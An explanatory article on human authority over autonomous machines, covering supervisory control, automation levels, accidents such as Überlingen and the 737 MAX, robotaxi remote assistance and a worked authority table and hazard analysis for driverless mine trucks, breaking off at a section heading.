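# Keeping human operators in command of dangerous autonomous machines

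## What being in command of a machine requires

Autonomous machines sense their surroundings, choose what to do next and move without waiting for a person. They include factory robots, driverless trucks on haul roads, automated aircraft and ships, and some weapons that can pick a target and fire. A mistake by any of them can kill someone. Most still have an operator, whose job is to direct, supervise or stop the machine, either on site or remotely. Engineers have studied that job since at least the 1960s, mostly under the name "supervisory control".

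Being in command of a machine means having both authority over it and control of it at the moment they are needed. Authority is the recognised right to decide what the machine does, or to stop it. Control is the power to change what it does, with or without that right. Responsibility is the duty to answer for the outcome. People confuse the three in everyday speech, but the differences tend to show up in accidents. An operator can be blamed for a crash they could not have prevented, and a passer-by can be within reach of a stop button without knowing whether they may press it.

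In a hypothetical open-pit mine, driverless trucks, each weighing 400 tonnes when loaded, haul ore from the shovels to a crusher. One controller in a control room assigns the trucks their destinations and follows them on a map. Surveyors, mechanics and shift bosses drive ordinary light vehicles on the same roads. People who work near the trucks carry a portable stop transmitter, a handset with a button that orders the trucks within radio range to halt. The controller sees the whole fleet, but only on a screen, while a person on the road has a very good view of one truck.

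### Supervisory control

Under manual control, the machine depends on the person's constant corrections. A driver feels the back of a truck slide, eases off, feels the result and corrects again, many times a minute, and if the driver stops correcting, the truck leaves the road. Under supervisory control, the person sets the machine's goals, watches it work and intervenes when needed, while the machine does the moment-to-moment steering and braking.

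The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing people. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, compares the computer to a knowledgeable member of staff who turns general orders into detailed actions and reports back in summary. In the report's strict definition, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop itself by measuring the effect of its actions through its own sensors and correcting them. The broad definition requires only that the computer condense raw data into a display or expand a short command into many detailed movements, with no correction along the way.

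The difference between the definitions matters in practice. A truck that closes its own control loop will correct its steering when the road turns out to be wet, while one that merely plays out a computed sequence of movements will not. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that a supervisor who sees and acts only through the computer may be unable to tell which is happening.

They also break the supervisor's work into a cycle of five functions: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning. Monitoring runs on a short loop of small adjustments, intervening sends the supervisor back to give new instructions, and learning feeds into plans only over a long loop. At the mine, the controller plans the shift's haulage, enters destinations, watches and adjusts, halts a truck that has strayed, and learns over a wet month that the north ramp floods. In *Automation*, Sheridan counts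 six functions because he separates diagnosing a problem from intervening in it. The separation is useful because many operators have a button that would end a problem but no way of recognising the problem in time.

The drawback, Sheridan and Hennessy write, is that the supervisor of a complex, partly automated system cannot be aware of everything happening in it. Nobody needs to be during normal operation, but when something breaks, the same separation between layers makes it very hard to work out what state the system is in.

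### Levels of automation and the control loop

The person's share of a decision can vary a good deal. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, introduced a ten-level scale that the field has used ever since. Its best-known wording is roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
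| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

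A looser set of terms describes the person as in, on or out of the control loop. A person *in* the loop must act or approve before anything happens, which covers levels 1 to 5. A person *on* the loop watches a machine that proceeds by itself, and can veto or halt it. This describes level 6, and also level 7 if there is still something to stop when the person is told. The person is *out* of the loop at level 10, and often in practice at levels 8 and 9. The match is rough because the scale concerns who decides and who is told, while the loop terms concern who can still intervene.

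A single level of automation for a whole machine is also too coarse. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A mine truck might steer and brake at level 10, propose a detour round a blocked road at level 5, and leave the decision to restart after an obstacle entirely to the human controller. The paper also warns that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, so a designer who raises the level of one function also changes somebody's job.

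Any such scale describes the intended division of labour. A mine could set its detours at level 6, with a veto window of one second, and truthfully describe its controller as on the loop, even though so short a window would give the controller no say over detours.

### Four conditions of command

The simplest supervisor in Sheridan and Hennessy's report is a lift operator. When the doors begin to close by themselves, the operator notices a passenger about to step in and presses a button to reopen them. This example contains everything that command requires: the operator can see what is happening, has time to act, has a button that works, and has an undisputed right to press it.

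Taking away any one of these is enough to end command, and a surplus of the others does not make up for it.

Operators must be able to see what is happening. Suppose a loaded truck comes down a ramp with fading brakes. Its speed control compensates by applying them harder, so the control-room screen shows a steady 25 kilometres an hour. The controller has several minutes, a working stop command and full authority to use it, but doesn't act because nothing looks wrong. By the time the speed climbs, the brakes have little stopping power left. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automatic control in industrial plants can hide a failure by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control. She recommended that automatic systems monitor themselves for unusual corrections and make their failures obvious.

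A operator in command of a machine needs time to act. Suppose a light vehicle pulls out from behind a stockpile, 30 metres in front of a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour. The truck will cover that distance in 2.7 seconds. Even if the controller is looking at the right camera with a finger on the stop button, those 2.7 seconds must cover human reaction, the delay in the radio link and braking. No display or training would make this arrangement safe. Bainbridge wrote that failures that develop within seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, the process should not be built.

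**Being in command requires a working means of acting.** In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, climbed over the safety fence around a robot arm to fix it, and the arm crushed him. The fence had an interlock, a device that cut the robot's power when someone opened it. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, a later retelling, his colleagues did not know the controls or that opening the fence would switch the robot off, so they looked on until someone managed to power it down. A faster stop might not have saved him. But his colleagues could see the danger, had time at least to try, and nobody would have objected. They lacked a working means of acting because they had never learned about the stop a few steps away.

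To be in command of a machine, a person must be recognised as entitled to act. Suppose a contractor at the mine sees a truck drifting towards the soft edge of a dump. The contractor has a working handset that can stop the truck, and most of a minute to use it. But last month a shift boss shouted at a surveyor for a stop that lost an hour's production, so the contractor radios for permission instead. The controller is on another call, and the truck goes over. Operators can also have control without authority. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

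The closest published match to this list is in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical machines run by AI. It observes that human intervention protects little when operators lack the information, time or authority to intervene effectively. It treats the means of acting separately, as "physical controllability", meaning whether the available sensors, motors and control can keep the machine in an acceptable state or bring it back to one. This is a considered judgement based on a review of other people's work, and no experiment supports the list as a whole. The case for the list is mostly logical. The examples show that each condition is necessary by removing it.

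The four conditions make command possible, but it is more doubtful that they are sufficient for an operator to exercise it well. An operator who has all four may still choose badly or not choose at all. Sheridan and Hennessy note that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the machine seems, whatever its real reliability, so a well-placed operator may do nothing during a failure out of misplaced confidence in the machine.

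The "working means" must also let the operator bring the machine to a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. According to the 2026 survey, stopping immediately can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with someone. Similarly, a truck that halts across a blind bend when the operator presses the stop button becomes an obstacle. Diplomats and lawyers debating autonomous weapons discuss a similar concern under the term "meaningful human control".

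### The death of Robert Williams

Robert Williams had almost none of what a person needs to be in command of a machine. He was 25 and worked at a Ford plant in Michigan where an automated system built by Litton Systems stored and fetched parts. In January 1979 he climbed to the third level of the storage racks while the system was still running. One of its transfer vehicles, weighing about a ton, struck him from behind and crushed him. According to Hackaday, half an hour passed before anyone found his body. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* describes him as the first human killed by a robot.

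Accounts of Williams's death differ on the date and on why he went in. The Michigan Court of Appeals, in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), puts the death on 26 January, a day later than the museum does, and says that he had gone in to investigate a malfunction. Hackaday says he was fetching parts by hand because the inventory system had gone wrong, while the museum says he was doing so because the robot was too slow. All three agree that the automation was falling short and that he went in among moving machinery to compensate.

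His family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn of its approach. A jury found Litton negligent and awarded $10 million. Litton settled for less and admitted no fault. It then tried to recover the money from Ford, alleging that Ford had broken a promise to train its workers and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout was on. (A lockout holds a machine's power off while someone is inside.) In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), the Michigan Supreme Court upheld the appeal court's refusal to let Litton recover the money, because a manufacturer sued for its own active fault cannot recover from the injured worker's employer without an express contract saying so. Neither appeal court decided whether Williams lacked training or whether the lockout was off. Some retellings give his lack of training as fact, but in the court record it remains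 an allegation by Litton, which had a financial interest in making it.

The family's claim and Litton's can both be true. A lockout protects only if somebody switches it on before going in, and if nobody had, nothing else protected Williams from the vehicle. He could not see it coming, so he had no time to react, and none of the accounts mentions a stop that he could have reached from the third level. The half hour before anyone found him suggests that no colleague was watching. Whatever rights he had over the machine on paper, there was no effective human check on it while he was inside. The courts spent years on which company would pay, which is a separate question from who could have stopped the vehicle.

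### Bainbridge's ironies

Williams was doing the kind of leftover job that Bainbridge's paper describes. The five-page paper deals mainly with process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, and includes some examples from aircraft cockpits. It has shaped most later thinking about the operator's role.

Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. But designers make errors too, and the operator has to deal with them. The operator must also do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has thought about as a job. The operator is usually left to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

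Taking over is the harder of the two tasks. Operators take over when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so they ought to be more skilled and less busy than average. Automation makes both less likely. Manual skill fades without use, and so does the operator's sense of what the process is currently doing. That sense takes time to build. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it. An operator who has to rescue a process in a hurry must make decisions with minimal information.

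People's attention lapses when they watch a screen on which little happens. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible for a more basic reason: the plant installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The person therefore cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was too weak for the task in the first place, the person may have no sound basis for judging the results either.

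The mine follows the same pattern. The trucks drive on dry, open road for days without help. The controller handles what they cannot: dust over a sensor, a breakdown across a junction with three light vehicles queuing behind it, a truck that has stopped for no visible reason. These cases are rare, have little in common, and always come up while the controller is doing something else.

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies and on experience of particular plants, and ran no experiment to test it. Some of the findings she cites show benefits from automation. In one set of studies, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots facing an emergency in the aircraft itself planned more deeply under autopilot, apparently because it freed them to think. Automation can therefore give operators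 time as well as take away practice, and her paper does not argue for a return to manual control. She suggested automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap, and a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if that idea seemed laughable. Nearly thirty years later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) looked for places in three technology-dependent fields where the problem persists.

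Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they seldom need a person and so give their operators the least practice. By her argument, the controller of a mine whose trucks have run for a year without an intervention needs training more than most, even though that mine will look like the obvious place to cut the training budget.

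## Deciding who has authority, and when it passes

A truck at the mine can receive conflicting orders. For example, the controller may send it to the crusher while a surveyor on the road presses the stop button and the truck's own safety system brakes for something neither of them has noticed. The mine has to decide in advance which order takes priority and how authority passes from one party to another, because nobody will have time to work this out in an emergency.

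### Matching authority to ability

In 2012 Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who were designing highly automated cars, added a fourth concept, ability, to authority, control and responsibility. Ability means having both the skill and the resources to do something, and the resources include time, tools and staff. Nobody, they argued, should have more authority than their ability covers, or more responsibility than their authority covers:

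ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

The signs compare parts of a task, and nobody can measure the quantities precisely.

The framework also distinguishes control authority, the right to carry out a task, from change authority, the right to change who carries it out. A mine truck needs control authority over its steering, but it does not need the change authority to switch itself back to driverless mode while a mechanic is in the cab.

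Comparing authority, ability, control and responsibility in pairs exposes faults in a design before an accident. Flemisch and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the automation does the whole task but the human keeps all the responsibility. The mine would come close to this if its rules held the controller responsible for every collision, including one with a light vehicle that pulls out 2.7 seconds ahead of a truck. A controller who has one second to veto an action has the authority to stop it but not the ability. The contractor who radios for permission instead of pressing the stop button is able to stop the machine but doubts his authority to do so.

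Other faults arise when the person's belief about who is in charge differs from the software's record. If a driver assumes that the car is steering while the software has registered the driver as steering, neither steers, which the framework calls a control deficit. In a control surplus, the driver and the car both steer and work against each other. Flemisch and colleagues considered the deficit more dangerous in a car, because a driver can usually end a surplus by taking more control.

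The framework is a way of checking designs, and its originators did not test whether designs that pass the check have fewer accidents. They also knowingly broke their own rule. In their emergency example, the driver is too slow to avoid a crash, so the car takes over, but the driver can still override it. They allowed this because the international Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances.

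### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers on the ground. When two aircraft converge, their TCAS units exchange signals so that one orders its crew to climb and the other orders its crew to descend.

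One air traffic controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft. He was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled the visual warning that would have alerted him to the conflict. Germany's air accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in their 2004 report:

1. About 50 seconds before the collision, TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic.
2. Seven seconds later the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly.
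3. After another seven seconds, as the Tupolev was starting down, TCAS ordered its crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed.
4. In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that the system was ordering a climb. Another crew member replied that the controller was guiding them down.
5. The controller, who did not know about the TCAS orders, repeated his instruction. The Tupolev's crew acknowledged it and kept descending.
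6. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent about 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller did not take the message in.

The aircraft collided just below 35,000 feet. All 71 people aboard died, many of them schoolchildren.

Each crew was obeying a recognised authority. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS, and probably also if the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev followed the controller. The investigators found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev operator's manual treated the controller's instructions as the more important protection and TCAS as an aid. The danger was already known, because in January 2001 two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

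In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation procedures, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS order even when it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre against the order. Once a pilot reports such an order, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The controller is also no longer responsible for keeping the aircraft apart from others that its manoeuvre affects.

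The rule gives authority to the more capable party. TCAS tracks the other aircraft closely and coordinates both manoeuvres, while the controller at Überlingen was working from a radar picture that refreshed only every several seconds. But a controller learns that authority has passed only when a pilot reports it, and at Überlingen that report came 23 seconds after the order.

### Software against pilots in the Boeing 737 MAX

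Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high. Software called MCAS then adjusted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could counter it with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could begin again about five seconds after they released the switch. The Indonesian crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed.

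Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, grade an agent's authority over a shared resource, such as a steering system. With *access*, the agent can use the resource when it is free. With *pre-emptability*, it can take the resource from the other agent. With a *control guarantee*, the other agent cannot take it back. When both agents have pre-emptability, each can keep taking control from the other indefinitely, which Tessier and Dehais describe as inefficient or even dangerous. The pilots and MCAS could each take control of the stabiliser from the other in this way, a control surplus that the pilots could not easily end.

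The pilots could get a control guarantee by using a pair of switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Indonesian crew did not know what was pushing the nose down. The Ethiopian crew had received instructions after the first crash and used the switches. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

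Boeing's revised software compares two sensors, acts only once for each high-nose event, and cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the control column. The pilots can now override the software even if they never work out what triggered it.

### When a machine should overrule a person

Airliners have long carried a more successful example than MCAS of a machine that overrules people. On Airbus aircraft since the A320, which entered service in 1988, the flight computers normally block commands that would take the aircraft outside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. Pilots who suddenly see a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly the steepest climb the wings can sustain. They do not have to judge how close they are to stalling and losing the lift they need.

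Boeing chose a softer version for its 777, in which the controls resist a dangerous command but pilots can override the resistance by applying more force. Both manufacturers' aircraft have very good safety records, so accident statistics have not shown which version is better.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use probability theory to examine cases where the machine itself initiates the transfer of authority. A simplified calculation shows what such an argument depends on. Suppose a machine detects a danger to which the person is not responding. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *M* the harm if nobody acts, and *F* the harm if the machine acts on a false alarm. If the machine's action would avert the danger, then overruling the person reduces the expected harm whenever

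*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

Suppose a fatal collision at the mine is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop. The truck should then brake even if the chance of a real obstacle is only a little over one in 10,000. But pushing an airliner's nose down near the ground because of a false alarm can be as deadly as the stall it is meant to prevent. *F* then equals *M*, and the machine should act only if the danger is more likely real than not. When a sensor has failed, the true probability of a stall may be close to zero. The original MCAS could not detect such a failure because it relied on a single sensor.

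Extra sensors reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying to Perth pitched sharply nose-down twice, injuring more than 100 people. The aircraft had three sensors measuring the angle of its wings to the airflow, but its flight computers mishandled a burst of false readings from one unit.

The case for letting the machine override the operator is strongest when its action is simple and would do little harm if mistaken, such as braking a truck on an empty road. Swerving the truck on a ramp with a drop on one side doesn't meet those conditions, however good its sensors are.

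### Operators in conflict with a robot

A rule about who prevails does not help a person who does not notice that control has shifted. Tessier and Dehais describe an experiment in which researchers at ISAE, the French aeronautics and space institute, staged such a failure.

Each of 13 participants supervised a distant ground robot as it searched for targets. The robot navigated by itself, but when it found a target, the participant had to take over and steer it, using a panoramic video display, to identify the target precisely. While the participant was doing this, the experimenter triggered a battery failure. A safety procedure then took control from the participant and sent the robot back to base.

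The screen signalled the change in three places. The battery icon turned from green to orange, the mode indicator blinked twice as it switched from "manual" to "supervised", and a status display showed "Back to base" in green. Eye-tracking showed that nine of the 13 participants saw none of these signals. They kept trying to identify the target while the robot tried to return to base, and either could take control from the other.

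Tessier and Dehais call this fixation attentional tunnelling, in which a person concentrates so hard on one task that they miss alarms. Adding another alarm may do little, since the person is already missing the existing ones. In a second experiment, with 11 participants, the researchers replaced the video display for four seconds with a message that the battery had failed and the robot was returning to base. Nine participants immediately gave control back. The other two said they had understood the conflict but thought they had time to finish before the battery ran out.

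The groups were small, the original alarms were rather faint, and for the second experiment Tessier and Dehais describe no comparison group that saw only the ordinary alarms. Even so, the improvement was large enough to take seriously. Designers should be careful about copying the remedy, because blanking the picture while the operator is steering past a person could cause an accident. The two participants who kept control had a different problem from the original nine. They had noticed the conflict and disagreed with the robot, and a better display would not have settled whether the operator or the robot should prevail.

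### Remote advice and remote driving

Commercial robotaxis also raise the question of whether the human or the machine prevails. When a driverless car gets stuck, a distant employee can give it advice (remote assistance) or take control of its motion (remote driving). Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, uses remote assistance. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its employees respond to requests from the car with advice that the automated system can use or reject. For example, an employee may suggest a path around an obstacle, but the car may wait because a cyclist is about to cross that path.

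In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating remote operators, Waymo described a tool that lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph (3 km/h), at fixed steering angles, to clear a traffic lane. Waymo wrote in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training. The driverless-truck company Aurora allows no remote driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that if no one answers a truck's request, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

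Tesla also uses remote advice but allows remote driving as a last resort. Tesla told the senator that an employee can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and its automated system grants access, and can then drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla argues that remote driving moves a badly placed car sooner than waiting for someone to reach it.

Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three collisions during remote driving. In July 2025, a remote operator in Austin drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph, and in May a third hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph while trying to get a car out of a dead-end road in Houston. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, relaying later Electrek reporting, adds two collisions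 from August, one with a parked SUV at about 0.4 mph and one with a dumpster at about 1 mph. In total, five of Tesla's 36 robotaxi incident reports involve remote driving.

Tesla's crash reports cannot show that remote driving is more dangerous than remote advice, because they only cover crashes. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, but calculating how often remote driving goes wrong would require the total number of interventions, which Tesla does not disclose. Its competitors don't either. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies the office questioned refused to say how often their remote staff intervene.

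All five collisions happened below Tesla's 10 mph cap. The cap limits the damage but does not help an operator see a stump in the grass. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was also in the car in the first two cases. Control had passed from the stuck car to an operator who was further away than the monitor and probably had a worse view.

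### A wrong answer about a school bus

A vehicle that makes the final decision can still act on a wrong answer from a human. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, on such a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car then asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

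Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the error was not unique to automation. But the car had done the right thing until a human gave it false information.

Senator Markey's office cites the case to challenge the companies' assurances that their vehicles ignore unsafe advice. The criticism is fair, although the case does not show that such a check never works. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. It is much less able to reject an answer when it asked for help because its own information was inadequate. Waymo's car had the authority to refuse the answer but apparently could not tell that the answer was wrong.

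The senator's office also asks whether the employee had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation. The employee was in Michigan, while the Waymo staff with foreign licences work overseas. A delay would probably have made little difference, because the car was standing still in front of a bus whose stop arms stayed out. The NTSB has not determined why the employee answered "No", or the probable cause of the incident. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

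Bad advice may not explain Waymo's other school-bus violations. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 before Waymo recalled its vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. A sensible precaution would still be to let one employee's "yes" keep the car waiting, but require a second employee to confirm a "no" before the car moves. This would delay the car at false alarms, and it would work only if the second employee looked at the scene independently.

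### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the moral and legal force of an accident, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she examined cases including the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447, where the focus on operators' mistakes drew attention away from the systems that had put them in a difficult position.

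The Überlingen controller suffered an extreme version of this. He had made a mistake, but other people had decided that one man could cover two workstations at night. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller. Three years later a Swiss court convicted four other employees of the air traffic company, including managers, of negligent homicide.

Remote assistance could create the same arrangement on a small scale. Waymo told Senator Markey that it immediately withdraws an employee's certification after a mistake and requires retraining before they return to live work. This may be good practice, but it would create a crumple zone if the company retrained the employee without fixing a badly worded question or an unclear camera view that had contributed to the mistake.

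Elish drew her argument from case histories, which cannot show how often operators take unfair blame. The term also does not apply to every operator who is blamed, since some have the information, time and means to prevent an accident and fail to use them. The ordering of ability, authority and responsibility provides a reasonable test. An investigator can ask what the operator was able to do in the time available, and hold the operator responsible for no more than that.

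### An authority table for the mine

The table below allocates authority over the mine's trucks. It is a worked example, and no standard prescribes it.

| Action | Who may order it | What the truck may do unprompted | Who prevails in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a parked truck | The controller, after the mechanic releases the truck | Nothing | The mechanic's lock or a failed self-check keeps the truck parked |
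| Redirect | The controller | Propose a detour | The controller chooses the route, but the truck will not enter a road that its sensors show as blocked |
| Slow | The controller | Slow down for road conditions or traffic | The lowest speed applies |
| Stop | The controller, or anyone with a handset | Stop for an obstacle or fault | A stop overrides every other order |
| Restart | The controller, after everyone who ordered a stop has released it | Nothing | Any unreleased stop or detected obstacle keeps the truck still |

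One person can stop a truck, but everyone concerned must agree before it restarts. This is because a mistaken restart can kill someone, whereas a mistaken stop usually loses a few minutes' haulage. Seniority makes no difference to a stop, so a shift boss cannot cancel one made by a surveyor.

Suppose a surveyor stops truck 12 with a handset. The controller sees an empty road on the map, assumes somebody pressed the button by accident, and orders a restart. The truck stays where it is because the surveyor has not released the stop. The controller calls the surveyor and learns that a mechanic is kneeling behind the truck, where neither the map nor the truck's sensors show him.

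Under these rules, if dust on a sensor looks like an obstacle, the controller cannot dismiss it from the control room, however obvious the mistake seems on camera. Somebody has to drive out and look. The mine accepts this delay to avoid what happened in Austin, where a distant person's wrong answer set a waiting vehicle moving. A stop can also leave a truck in a bad place, such as a blind bend, and the controller must then halt the traffic behind it.

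Responsibility should be divided in the same way. The controller answers for the destinations and restarts they order. A person who presses a handset in good faith should not have to answer for the lost production. The mine and the truck's manufacturer answer for collisions that develop too fast for the controller to prevent, because they chose the speeds, sensors and road layout.

### Handing over a truck

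Sometimes a person has to take over an autonomous truck that has stopped, for example when dust has blocked its sensors at a junction. The handover is risky because a misunderstanding could leave nobody in control.

Pilots hand over control through a spoken exchange. As taught in the United States, the pilot giving up the controls says so, the other pilot confirms having them, and the first repeats the statement. The European project HAVEit, on which Flemisch and colleagues worked, built a similar check into cars. The automation gave up control only after it detected that the driver had taken over, for instance from hands on the wheel and pressure on a pedal. If the driver did not respond to escalating alarms, the car stopped itself safely. Drivers in the project's tests understood these transitions well, although some designs matched their expectations better than others.

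The mine could combine the two methods:

1. **Offer.** The truck stops and holds its brakes. It alerts the controller, who assigns a driver. The message states what the driver will take over, why, and the truck's load, slope and brake condition.
2. **Acceptance.** The driver climbs into the cab, checks the surroundings, presses the brake pedal and then an "accept" button, and tells the controller by radio: "I have truck 12."
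3. **Confirmation.** The truck detects the pressure on the pedal and gives up control. The cab display and the controller's map both change to "manual", and the controller replies: "You have truck 12."

If the driver does not accept, the truck keeps holding its brakes. The ISAE experiment suggests that a small change of icon is not enough, so the procedure has to require a deliberate response, and the truck must not treat a lack of response as acceptance.

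Returning the truck to driverless operation requires the same exchange in reverse. The driver parks, offers the truck back and waits for the system to confirm that it is holding the brakes. The controller orders a restart only after the driver has left the cab and reported being clear of the truck. Until then, anyone with a handset can still stop the truck, but the controller's route changes go to the driver by radio and have no effect on the steering.

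## Analysing how control can be lost

The mine's authority table sets out who may give which order, but it does not show how an order that follows the table can still lead to a collision. Engineers look for such sequences in advance through hazard analysis, in which they work through a design on paper to find ways it could hurt someone. With the older methods, they mostly look for parts that could break. That is not enough for autonomous machines, which have injured people while every part was working.

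### A collision in which nothing broke

WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night shift at an open-pit mine with driverless trucks. A control-room operator sent a truck round a turning loop to reach an excavator, which meant turning right at an intersection. The intersection existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. A water cart with a driver was coming the other way. The driver realised where the truck was heading and tried to get clear. The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 kilometres an hour it could not avoid the collision. The driver had minor injuries.

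The regulator's list of causes contains no broken part, so the two best-known methods of hazard analysis would probably have missed this accident.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of parts. For each part, the analyst writes down how it could fail and what would follow. If a brake line leaks, the truck takes longer to stop. FMEA is thorough about single failures and shows mechanics what to inspect. A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, such as a truck hitting a vehicle at a crossing, and works down to its possible causes. The analyst joins causes with AND if all of them are needed to cause the event, and with OR if any one is enough. Fault trees are good at finding combinations of failures, such as a weak brake that matters only when an obstacle sensor is also blind.

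An FMEA of the truck would have covered its brakes, sensors and radio, none of which the regulator blamed. A fault tree could have included a box for "crossing not marked on the ground", but only if the analyst had already thought of it.

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, argue that this weakness comes from studying a system's parts separately, which works if the parts behave the same way separately as they do together. They give a harmless example in which they did not. A car-hire firm in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the device and the ferry both worked as designed, but the ferry's motion triggered the device and the cars were stuck on board until tow trucks arrived.

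### Naming losses and hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, treats an accident as a failure of control. Control can be lost through a broken part, for example, or a misunderstanding between two people. The analysis has four steps, and engineers turn its results into requirements. The worked example is a crossing at the mine, where a road for light vehicles cuts across a haul road.

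The analyst starts with losses, meaning anything the people involved cannot accept. At the crossing these are:

- **L-1:** someone dies or is injured.
- **L-2:** a vehicle suffers damage.
- **L-3:** the mine loses production.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. The crossing has two:

- **H-1:** a truck comes closer to a person or another vehicle than the mine's minimum distance (leads to L-1 and L-2).
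- **H-2:** a truck stands where approaching traffic cannot avoid it (leads to L-1, L-2 and L-3).

"Brake failure" does not belong on this list because it is a cause of H-1, and naming some causes this early tends to make analysts miss others. Rain does not belong either, because the mine cannot control it. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards.

Reversing each hazard gives a rule for the whole system. For H-1, the rule is that trucks must keep the minimum distance. If they don't, a fallback rule applies, and the system must detect the breach and limit the harm.

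### Drawing the control structure

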